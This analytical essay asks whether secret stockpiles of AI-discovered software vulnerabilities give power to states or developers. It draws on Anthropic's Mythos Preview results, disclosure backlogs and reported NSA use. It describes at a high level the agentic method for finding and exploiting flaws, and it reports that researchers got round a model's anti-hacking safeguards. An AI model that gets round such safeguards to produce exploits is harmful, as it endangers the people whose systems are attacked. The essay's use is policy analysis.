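# Secret stockpiles of AI-discovered software vulnerabilities and the power they confer

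## What a software vulnerability is, and why a secret one might confer power

A software vulnerability is an error in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owner did not intend. Almost every large program has some. People who find one often tell the maker, who then repairs the program, but they can also keep it secret for later use. A collection of these secret vulnerabilities is called a stockpile, and intelligence agencies built stockpiles long before AI could help them.

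For most of that history, the supply depended on a fairly small number of very skilled people. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a model built by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic began reporting the flaws to the software's makers. A government or another frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) might instead keep such flaws secret. The question is whether doing so would give it power, even if the rest of society made little use of AI.

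### The life of one flaw

Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Programmers created it by accident through the combination of three separate changes to the kernel between 2011 and 2017, according to an Azerbaijani government notice, *A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years*. Flaws can start without anybody doing anything obviously wrong. Carlini and colleagues describe an error in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. The error dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it.

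Copy Fail then stayed in the kernel for nine years, which is long but not extraordinary. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a vulnerability in such code typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, a little over four years. That estimate is probably too high, because the method often counted every earlier version of a program as affected. But the oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years.

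Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found Copy Fail with Xint Code, the firm's AI tool for analysing source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel*. The scan took about an hour, by Xint Code's own account. Copy Fail was a zero-day until Lee told the people who maintain the kernel about it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, who has therefore had zero days to fix it, so no patch, or repair, exists.

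Not everyone defines "zero-day" this way, and the definition greatly affects the count. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public, and reports 90 for all of 2025. Anthropic counts any flaw the developers did not know about, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack, and reports thousands from a few weeks of searching. Comparing the two figures therefore means comparing detected attacks with discoveries. The flaws Anthropic found also stop being zero-days in the strict sense once the developer learns of them, even though more than 99% still had no patch in April 2026.

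To use a vulnerability, someone has to write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw to gain some effect, such as control of a machine. Some flaws never become working exploits, and Carlini and colleagues thought the one in FFmpeg would be hard to turn into one. Other flaws can be exploited but give an attacker only part of what they need. Copy Fail gives full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary user account on it, so an outsider would first need another way in. Several exploits used in sequence, each to pass one layer of defence, make an exploit chain. Charrier and colleagues saw several chains in 2025 that needed three or more vulnerabilities to reach a single objective. This is one reason the holder of a stockpile can usually do fewer things with it than there are flaws in it.

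A finder with a working exploit can use it, keep it or disclose the flaw, which means telling the maker so that the maker can write a patch. (Security writers also use "disclosure" for the later announcement to the public.) Lee disclosed Copy Fail to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. If he had kept it secret and attacked with it, he might have been able to continue for a long time. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. Once the flaws were public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The sample is small and leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. But the pattern makes sense, because attackers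 use a flaw sparingly when they want to keep it secret, and many more attackers use it once it is public.

The Linux kernel's maintainers committed a patch for Copy Fail on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 29 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). A working exploit was online within a day, and by 30 April attacks had been reported. That Friday the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using (The Hacker News, 2026). Civilian federal agencies had until 15 May to fix it (CyberInsider, 2026).

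By this stage Copy Fail was an N-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known but still present on many machines. It is hard to say exactly when it became one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, puts the change at the release of the patch, which would make Copy Fail an N-day from 1 April. But Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* notes that some major versions of Linux had still not shipped the fix to their users when the news broke four weeks later.

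A flaw can be exploited until the owners of the affected machines install the patch. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, therefore counts a flaw's exploitable lifetime from the release of the faulty code to the patch's installation. Owners can be slow to install patches. CyberScoop reported that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US agency's catalogue, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

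Because of these delays, an attacker who would accept any victim can exploit public flaws for free and find plenty of machines still vulnerable. A zero-day is useful mainly against a particular target that patches promptly, and such targets (ministries, armed forces, big technology companies) are often the ones a state cares about.

Some evidence suggests that attackers rely less on slow patching than they used to. Google's analysts put the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 2025 estimate means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. That shouldn't be taken as typical of individual flaws, though. As Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out, an average of this kind mixes zero-days with N-days,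 whose intervals have opposite signs, and a few very long secret campaigns could lower it by themselves.

Outsiders can see least of the early part of a flaw's life. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks. They could date the public announcement for 98% of the flaws and a patch for under 16%, but the records never gave the date on which somebody told the maker. Stockpiled flaws are still in this unrecorded period, so most of what outsiders know about stockpiles comes from leaks, official statements and attacks that somebody caught.

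### Three things that can spread

When people ask whether a cyber capability has spread, they may mean knowledge of a particular flaw, the ability to find flaws, or the vulnerable software itself. Each of these can spread without the others.

A zero-day is valuable only while few people know about it and many use the software that contains it. In late March 2026 Copy Fail met both conditions. Nearly every major version of Linux released since 2017 contained it, and as far as anyone can tell, the only people who knew about it worked at one security firm or on the kernel. By early May the software was still nearly as widespread, but the flaw was public and any organisation that paid attention could protect itself. An equally secret flaw in a program with forty users would have been worth very little, unless one of them was the target.

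A government that keeps a flaw in widely used software such as Linux secret also leaves its own country's servers open to anyone else who finds it.

The ability to find flaws affects a secret's value less directly, through the chance of rediscovery, which is the finding of a held flaw by someone else, independently of the holder. While only a few teams in the world can search a piece of code well, a flaw that one of them has found may stay hidden for years. If anyone can rent a model that does the job in an hour, the holder has to assume that other people are looking. The time for which a held flaw stays both secret and usable is its shelf life. Rediscovery can end it, and so can a defender who notices an attack and works backwards to the flaw. It can also end by sheer luck, when a programmer rewrites the faulty code for some unrelated reason. (The FFmpeg flaw shows the same luck running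 the other way, since a rewrite created it.)

### The case that AI's effects come slowly

Most technologies make a country or a company powerful by spreading through it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the same of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, product development, adoption and diffusion. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use grows. They argue that large economic and social effects come only with adoption and diffusion, which take decades because organisations must change how they work. They compare AI to electricity, which barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.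 The gains came only once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line.

A secret exploit looks like a counterexample to the idea that technologies confer power by spreading through an economy. Its holder needs only a capable model, a small team and a target that already uses the vulnerable software. Industry doesn't have to reorganize around the exploit, which would lose most of its value if it spread.

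Narayanan and Kapoor's essay expressly excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they grant that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They base their case for calm about misuse instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how much societies invest in defence. A powerful stockpile would therefore not strictly refute them, but it would show that we can infer little about this kind of power from their argument about slow diffusion in the economy.

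### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that a secret stockpile confers power can be put as five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion.

1. AI finds many flaws that others have missed. The second half of this matters as much as the first. If ten other teams can find the same flaw with the same tool, it is not much of a secret.

2. A holder can keep them. Somebody has to be able to stay silent and also want to. Anthropic, for one, has committed itself to publishing the details of certain flaws no more than 135 days after it reports them to the maker. A company with that policy holds flaws only in passing, though at any given moment it may know of thousands that the public does not.

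3. They stay secret long enough to matter. How long that is depends on the purpose. A single theft of documents might need an afternoon, while a standing ability to switch off a rival's power grid needs a flaw, or a steady supply of replacements, that will still work on some unknown day years from now.

4. A small organisation can turn them into strategic effects. A strategic effect is a change in what a rival state or group can do or chooses to do, beyond the hacked machine itself. The usual example is Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but an example of success does not tell us how many people and how much preparation it took.

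5. Power therefore follows without broad adoption of AI. This could fail even if the other four premises held. The holder might still need a large base of engineers, analysts and well-defended computers at home, and theorists of national power disagree about how much a technical lead is worth to a country without one.

The premises are also in tension with each other. If AI makes flaws easy to find, which supports premise 1, it probably makes them easier for other people to find too, which undermines premise 3. Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) only months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, if a leading model filled a stockpile in spring, rivals would be able to search with similar skill by the following winter. Large programs may contain so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case the holder's flaws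 could stay secret even after the tools spread. Premises 3 and 4 are in tension as well, because every use of an exploit against a rival gives that rival a chance to detect it.

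## How AI systems find unknown flaws, and how many they have found

Skilled attackers have never examined most software closely. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a researcher who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws professionally, attributes this to a shortage of expert attention. The few people able to find difficult flaws concentrated on browsers and other prized targets, learning details such as how font libraries arrange their memory, and mostly left routers, printers and databases alone. The essay argues that AI agents (models that run programs and act on the results over many steps) change this because they have learned every documented type of flaw in training and can keep searching for as long as someone pays for the computing.

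If so, the supply of secret flaws now depends more on budgets than on talent. But premise 1 is that AI finds many flaws *that others have missed*, and there is much better evidence that AI finds many flaws than that others would have missed them.

### The search

To find vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code into a container, an isolated environment with no connection to the internet or to other machines. They start an agent inside the container and ask it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. If it finds a flaw, it reports the flaw with an input that demonstrates it and steps for reproducing it. Otherwise, it reports that it found nothing.

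Hundreds of agents with identical instructions would tend to find the same flaw, so the team first has the model rate every file in the program from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet might get a 5. Many agents then work in parallel, each concentrating on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting. This filters out real flaws that would affect only one user in a million under unusual conditions.

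The most reliable check uses a tool called AddressSanitizer, which halts a running program when it detects a memory error, meaning that the program has read or written outside the memory set aside for it. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are of this kind. If the agent has imagined the flaw, its input doesn't trigger the halt and the report fails the check. Anthropic had earlier sent 112 flaws found by its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real.

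Logic errors are harder to confirm because a general-purpose detector wouldn't recognise, for example, that a login page had admitted the wrong person. Carlini and colleagues report finding many logic errors too, including some that let an outsider become an administrator, but they concede that they have no near-perfect check for these.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained its skill at finding flaws from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training, so other developers can expect something similar as their own models improve. The search method is also public. According to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Carlini had already run a cruder version with Opus 4.6, giving the model one file at a time and then asking it to verify its own reports, and Anthropic's team used that model to find 500 validated high-severity flaws. The essay estimates that anyone could write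 the necessary scripts in 15 minutes. A developer's lead in finding flaws therefore comes from its model and computing budget.

### What the experiments measured

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and Anthropic's experiments tested them in different mixtures.

The search for flaws in OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. One was in a line of code that automated testing tools had executed five million times without detecting it, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

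At the OpenBSD rate, searching a thousand programs of similar size would cost about $20 million, which many governments could afford. That estimate excludes the wages of the people who check the results, and the flaws found would vary widely in usefulness. The 27-year-old flaw, the most serious that the thousand OpenBSD runs found, lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over.

The Firefox experiment, by contrast, tested only whether the models could exploit flaws. They started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits. Mythos Preview wrote 181 and got partial control in another 29 cases. These exploits worked against the engine run on its own, so an attacker would still have needed a way past the browser's other defences. Even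 so, a jump from 2 to 181 is hard to attribute to luck or a slightly better prompt.

A third test measured both finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts outside data). It grades the worst crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which neither of the other models did. With the same number of attempts, it caused a little over twice as many low-level crashes as either of them, but most of the advance seems to have been in exploiting flaws.

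Mythos Preview sometimes found and exploited a flaw with no human help after the first request. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it took several hours to find a 17-year-old flaw and write an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of certain file servers. (A separate security firm got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.) The defences that normally block this kind of attack happened not to cover that piece of code, which helped. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked for an exploit of this general type in the evening and had a working one by morning.

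Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did better when the attacker already had an account on the machine, producing nearly a dozen exploits by chaining together two to four vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues also gave it a list of 100 publicly known kernel flaws and had it select the 40 most promising and try to exploit them. It succeeded with more than half. Anyone using this model to build a stockpile in April 2026 would thus have had far more flaws in Linux than ways to break into a Linux server remotely.

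### Counting the flaws

Anthropic's claim in April to have found "thousands" of severe flaws was partly an extrapolation. Human experts had checked 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the experts agreed as often on the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that 198 reviews were a thin basis for such a claim.

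Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had by then assessed 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical, so the model's ratings were much more inflated than the first 198 reviews had suggested. If the flaws still awaiting review resemble those already reviewed, 62.4% of the 6,202, or nearly 3,900, would be high or critical, which roughly supports the claim of thousands.

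By the same date, the partners had together found an even larger number, more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them severe. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 in version 150 of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This comparison is useful because Mozilla was searching much the same program both times, and the earlier search should already have removed some of the easier flaws. But Mozilla may well have searched harder the second time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the change of model.

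For open-source software there are newer figures. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains showed 37,966 candidates on 2 November. They came from Mythos Preview, from later models of the same class and from other Claude models, and the dashboard does not separate them. It gives these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
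| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first row, the number of candidates, is the one that reaches headlines, but it is the least informative. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Outside firms have reviewed about one in six. The confirmed total is much more reliable, but it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. Neither kind would be very useful in a stockpile. The rows are also not stages that every flaw passed through in order, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside check.

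The security company VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of these numbers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts the flaws credited to Anthropic in public records, mainly by CVE, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability. VulnCheck found 442 by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks using only two of them. The count is evidence that one company's model does not account for most new flaws, but it covers only published flaws, and publication comes at the end of a slow process. Two out of 442 is not an unusually low share, since attackers use only a tiny fraction of published flaws, whoever finds them.

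VulnCheck also noticed that entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger had risen from 2 to about 1,650 in two months. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own, so the rise doesn't support VulnCheck's conclusion that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, which would have been important for premise 1. Flaws already known elsewhere are marked "withdrawn", a category that held 419 entries and also includes retractions and edited records. VulnCheck gave better evidence of overlap in an earlier post. It described several flaws whose patches appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, and recalled one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the startup AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

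Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, made a more basic complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He wrote in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it would not release. Anthropic answers that publishing the details before a patch exists would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short string computed from the full description, so that anyone can later check that the description has not changed. The hash proves that Anthropic had written the description by a certain date, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the flaw is serious until the description is released.

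### A better model or a bigger search

Even if the totals are about right, they could reflect the amount of searching more than the skill of the model. In that case, a rival with an ordinary model and enough money could find the same flaws. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on this in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

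The reviewers had little doubt that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. They combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model writes exploits, into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because they relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released that June, was only modestly better than its predecessor.

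The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Epoch AI found that severe vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview, but it fits equally well with the arrival of up to $100 million in free credits for using it, along with a competing programme from OpenAI. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them. The partners received the credits, so their favourable reports deserve some caution for the same reason.

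Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote the review, thinks much of the difference comes from opportunity. He writes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that nobody had ever looked for vulnerabilities in most of this code, which left the easiest ones for Mythos Preview to find. In his view, exploits can be very hard to write, but the underlying flaws are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right file looking for them. His best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed, and that no later model will find as many old flaws. The further 15,000 candidates that Anthropic added between May and November don't refute this, because they include unchecked reports and the scanning continued throughout that period.

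AISLE gave this view some support, claiming that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased once they were pointed at the right code. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because whoever picks out the faulty passage has already done much of the searching. A small model shown thousands of harmless passages may raise so many false alarms that nobody can find the real flaw among them. Small models are cheap enough to run over every passage in a program, but whether they would do as a substitute depends largely on how often they flag sound code as faulty. Recognising a handful of famous flaws doesn't measure that. According to the Epoch AI review, Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

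In its May report, Anthropic acknowledges that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, but maintains that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are less capable of exploiting the flaws they find.

The hardest case for Mythos Preview was curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of products. Its maintainers have audited the code for years and had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, saw no evidence that it found anything more advanced than the earlier tools had. For years curl had received so much worthless AI-written material that the project stopped paying rewards for reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that this had given way to "high quality chaos" by around March 2026. That was a month before Anthropic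 announced Mythos Preview, so other models must already have been producing good reports, which supports his view.

Later rounds of scanning haven't changed the impression much. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can opt into, and VulnCheck reports that of 34 published findings in curl, the maintainers rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Stenberg also describes an AI scanning effort in which 41 of 45 findings identified genuine problems. They were so trivial, and so unlikely to trouble any user, that he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if this continued. (A report can be right about a bug and wrong in calling it a vulnerability.)

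Curl is not representative of all careful projects. Mythos Preview found many flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox, which also have good reputations. Curl is much smaller than a browser or an operating system, and people had already searched it repeatedly with similar tools, so it may be an early example of a program in which AI has found most of the flaws that current models can find. Someone building a stockpile would do better to search large programs, or obscure ones that nobody has scanned.

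### What the public record shows

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, gives the broadest view of how serious AI's findings are. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. AI was not the only cause, as a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the disclosures.

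Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs of their choosing on someone else's machine. Google also rated 58% of the probably AI-found flaws medium-risk and 39% low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

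By subtraction, about 3% of flaws in both groups rate above medium. AI seems to have moved the typical finding from low risk to medium without raising the share of the most dangerous. Google reserves its high rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably without overcoming any major obstacle, so a flaw that allows remote code execution can still fall short of it. The number of high-risk disclosures nevertheless rose from 131 in January to 350 in August (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). That number matters more than the percentage to a holder who wants a few excellent flaws.

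Google warned that researchers tend to point AI agents at critical systems rather than at software in general, which by itself would make the AI results in the comparison look more serious. It also warned that public records often don't mention that AI found a flaw, so some of the "other" flaws belong in the AI group.

Attacks have also grown, but mostly through N-days. Attackers exploited an average of 18 different flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025, while zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11. Google suspects that attackers find it easier to use AI on patches and published descriptions than to search for new flaws. August was an exception, with 22 zero-days, but one month is not enough to show a trend. These figures don't rule out a growing stockpile of unused flaws.

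### Software without public source code

Nearly all of the checkable evidence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can download. Makers of closed software distribute only the finished program, in a form meant for machines. Carlini and colleagues have Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from that program, then give it both the reconstruction and the original and run the usual search offline. They found flaws in closed browsers and operating systems, including some that gave them full control of smartphones and others that let an ordinary user of a desktop computer take it over. None had a public patch in April, so outsiders could not verify them. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that closed source is now a very weak defence, because even junior teams could already work backwards from the finished program, and AI agents can reason directly from the machine's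 instructions.

The method requires a copy of the program, and much important software runs only on its owner's servers, where outsiders can send it requests but can't run it in a container. Makers of closed software also have an advantage that makers of open software lack, because they can search the original code while everyone else has to work from a reconstruction. Project Glasswing's partners include Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Glasswing* that when such companies find and quietly patch flaws in their own products, the repairs never appear in Anthropic's public ledger. A state that had secretly collected flaws in Windows could lose some of them this way without learning who else had found them.

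## Who holds undisclosed AI-found flaws

By November 2026 Anthropic had reported more than 4,000 flaws for which it knew of no patch. Project Glasswing's partners had found over ten thousand severe flaws in their own software by May, and probably hadn't repaired them all. At least one intelligence agency had used the same models. Many organisations therefore know of serious flaws that the public doesn't. This isn't enough to establish Premise 2, because a holder gains lasting power only if it can stay silent about the flaws for as long as it likes and use them when it chooses.

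### Stockpiles, backlogs and the ability to search

The holder of a stockpile keeps flaws from the software's maker so that they remain usable. A backlog builds up when a finder wants flaws repaired but finds them faster than people can repair them. The two may contain the same flaws and be equally useful to a thief. But the holder of a backlog intends to tell someone else about every serious flaw in it, so those flaws will eventually stop being secret if it follows its own rules.

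An organisation with a strong model may have no stockpile and still be able to find new flaws when it wants them, but it can't count on finding the one it needs. Anthropic ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel and got no working remote exploit. A stockpile of finished, tested exploits is therefore useful to a government that needs to get into a particular server within days.

Over a longer period, the ability to search for flaws is probably worth more than a stockpile of them. Every patch shrinks a stockpile, and only more searching or buying can refill it. A searcher can also choose the programs that a particular rival uses, whereas Anthropic's public backlog covers the open-source projects that the company chose to scan for defensive reasons. The exception would be a discovery so general that no ordinary search could replace it. The cryptographic weaknesses that US agencies announced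 in December 2026 may be an example.

### Anthropic's backlog

Under Anthropic's disclosure rules, Carlini and colleagues sort everything the model finds and send the most severe flaws to professional reviewers, who confirm them before anyone contacts the maintainers. Without this check, the maintainers would face more reports than they could read. Once a flaw is confirmed, the maintainers hear about it privately and have time to write a patch.

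Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw after a fixed period. In May it said its policy followed the software industry's convention, which it described as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch. Carlini and colleagues put the outer limit at 90 plus 45 days, counted from the report to the maintainer.

If the disclosure deadline runs from the report rather than the discovery, an unreported flaw has no deadline. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, while Anthropic had reported 5,087, including 3,225 that had skipped the outside check. If none of those 3,225 were also among the confirmed findings, Anthropic had not reported roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws to any maintainer. Maintainers already knew about some of these, and others were not worth repairing, so fewer than that were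 useful secrets, but outsiders cannot tell how many fewer.

Anthropic publishes hashes of its descriptions of undisclosed flaws. Each hash proves that Anthropic had the description by a certain date without revealing the flaw, since nobody can work out the text from the hash. One hash from April is for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that cloud companies use to separate customers who share a physical server. Carlini and colleagues did not identify the program or the error.

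The patching figures have improved, though from a very low base. On 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. On 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. The patched share thus doubled while the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates maintainers patched about three flaws a day, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. (Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without telling the finder, so the true figures are probably a little better.)

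The April figure, that over 99% of the flaws had no patch, used a different base, covering everything the model had found, reported or not. On that basis, the patched share in November was still under 2% of the 37,966 candidates.

Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people who can check reports and write and distribute patches. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Their requests are good evidence that the flaws are a backlog, not a disguised stockpile, since someone hoarding flaws would have no reason to send maintainers more reports than they can handle.

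The time limit also works against hoarding, because publishing a flaw ends the holder's advantage, but if the flaw is still unpatched, publication makes it available to everyone. All 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May reached the 135-day limit by 4 October. Even if every patch known in November was for one of these flaws, at least 967 would have reached their publication date unpatched, unless Anthropic granted extensions or withdrew the reports.

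Outsiders have had trouble checking how closely Anthropic follows its rules. VulnCheck found that the company's public ledger listed 27 repaired flaws nearly three weeks after it launched, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. The ledger also omitted the one flaw from the original April announcement that had a public identifier. Slow bookkeeping could explain both gaps, but an incomplete ledger is weak evidence that the company isn't withholding flaws.

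### What would stop a developer from using its backlog

Apart from the law and the likely damage to its business, the main obstacle to Anthropic exploiting the flaws it finds is that other people know about many of them. If an attack used a flaw that Anthropic had reported, the maintainer would have few suspects, and the outside reviewers would also recognise the flaw. This protection doesn't cover flaws that Anthropic has found but shown to nobody.

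The published hashes are a limited check on Anthropic. After an attack, they could show that the company already knew about the flaw that was used, which would be embarrassing. But Anthropic decides what to hash, so the hashes can't show that it holds no other flaws or that it hasn't used the ones it holds.

The company also sets these rules itself. In April Carlini and colleagues wrote that they might eventually have to relax human review, and promised to announce any such change in advance. By November most reports were reaching maintainers without the outside firms' check. That may well have been a sensible way to save time, but it shows how much the company's practice can change in seven months. None of these rules would stop an employee from copying the list.

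A developer must also control who can use its model to search for flaws. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, for vetted organisations, had some of those safeguards removed. Researchers at Amazon then claimed to have got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify exploitable flaws, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Anthropic disputed how much this mattered, saying that ordinary users had not gained the more sensitive abilities reserved for Mythos. It also trained a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. People who get past such a filter can start building their own backlog of flaws instead of stealing one.

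Authorised users could do the same. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 150, in more than 15 countries, and in October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify. Anthropic asked the original partners to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", which leaves them considerable discretion. A company has an obvious reason to repair flaws it finds in its own products, but an intelligence agency that scans somebody else's products may not.

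### What the NSA has

The US National Security Agency (NSA) can use software flaws both to collect foreign communications and to help protect the government's own networks. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department had done so after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but most other organisations with access were looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

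The Financial Times went further in June, reporting that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help adapt it (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The newspaper's sources, unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only teaching the agency to use the model.

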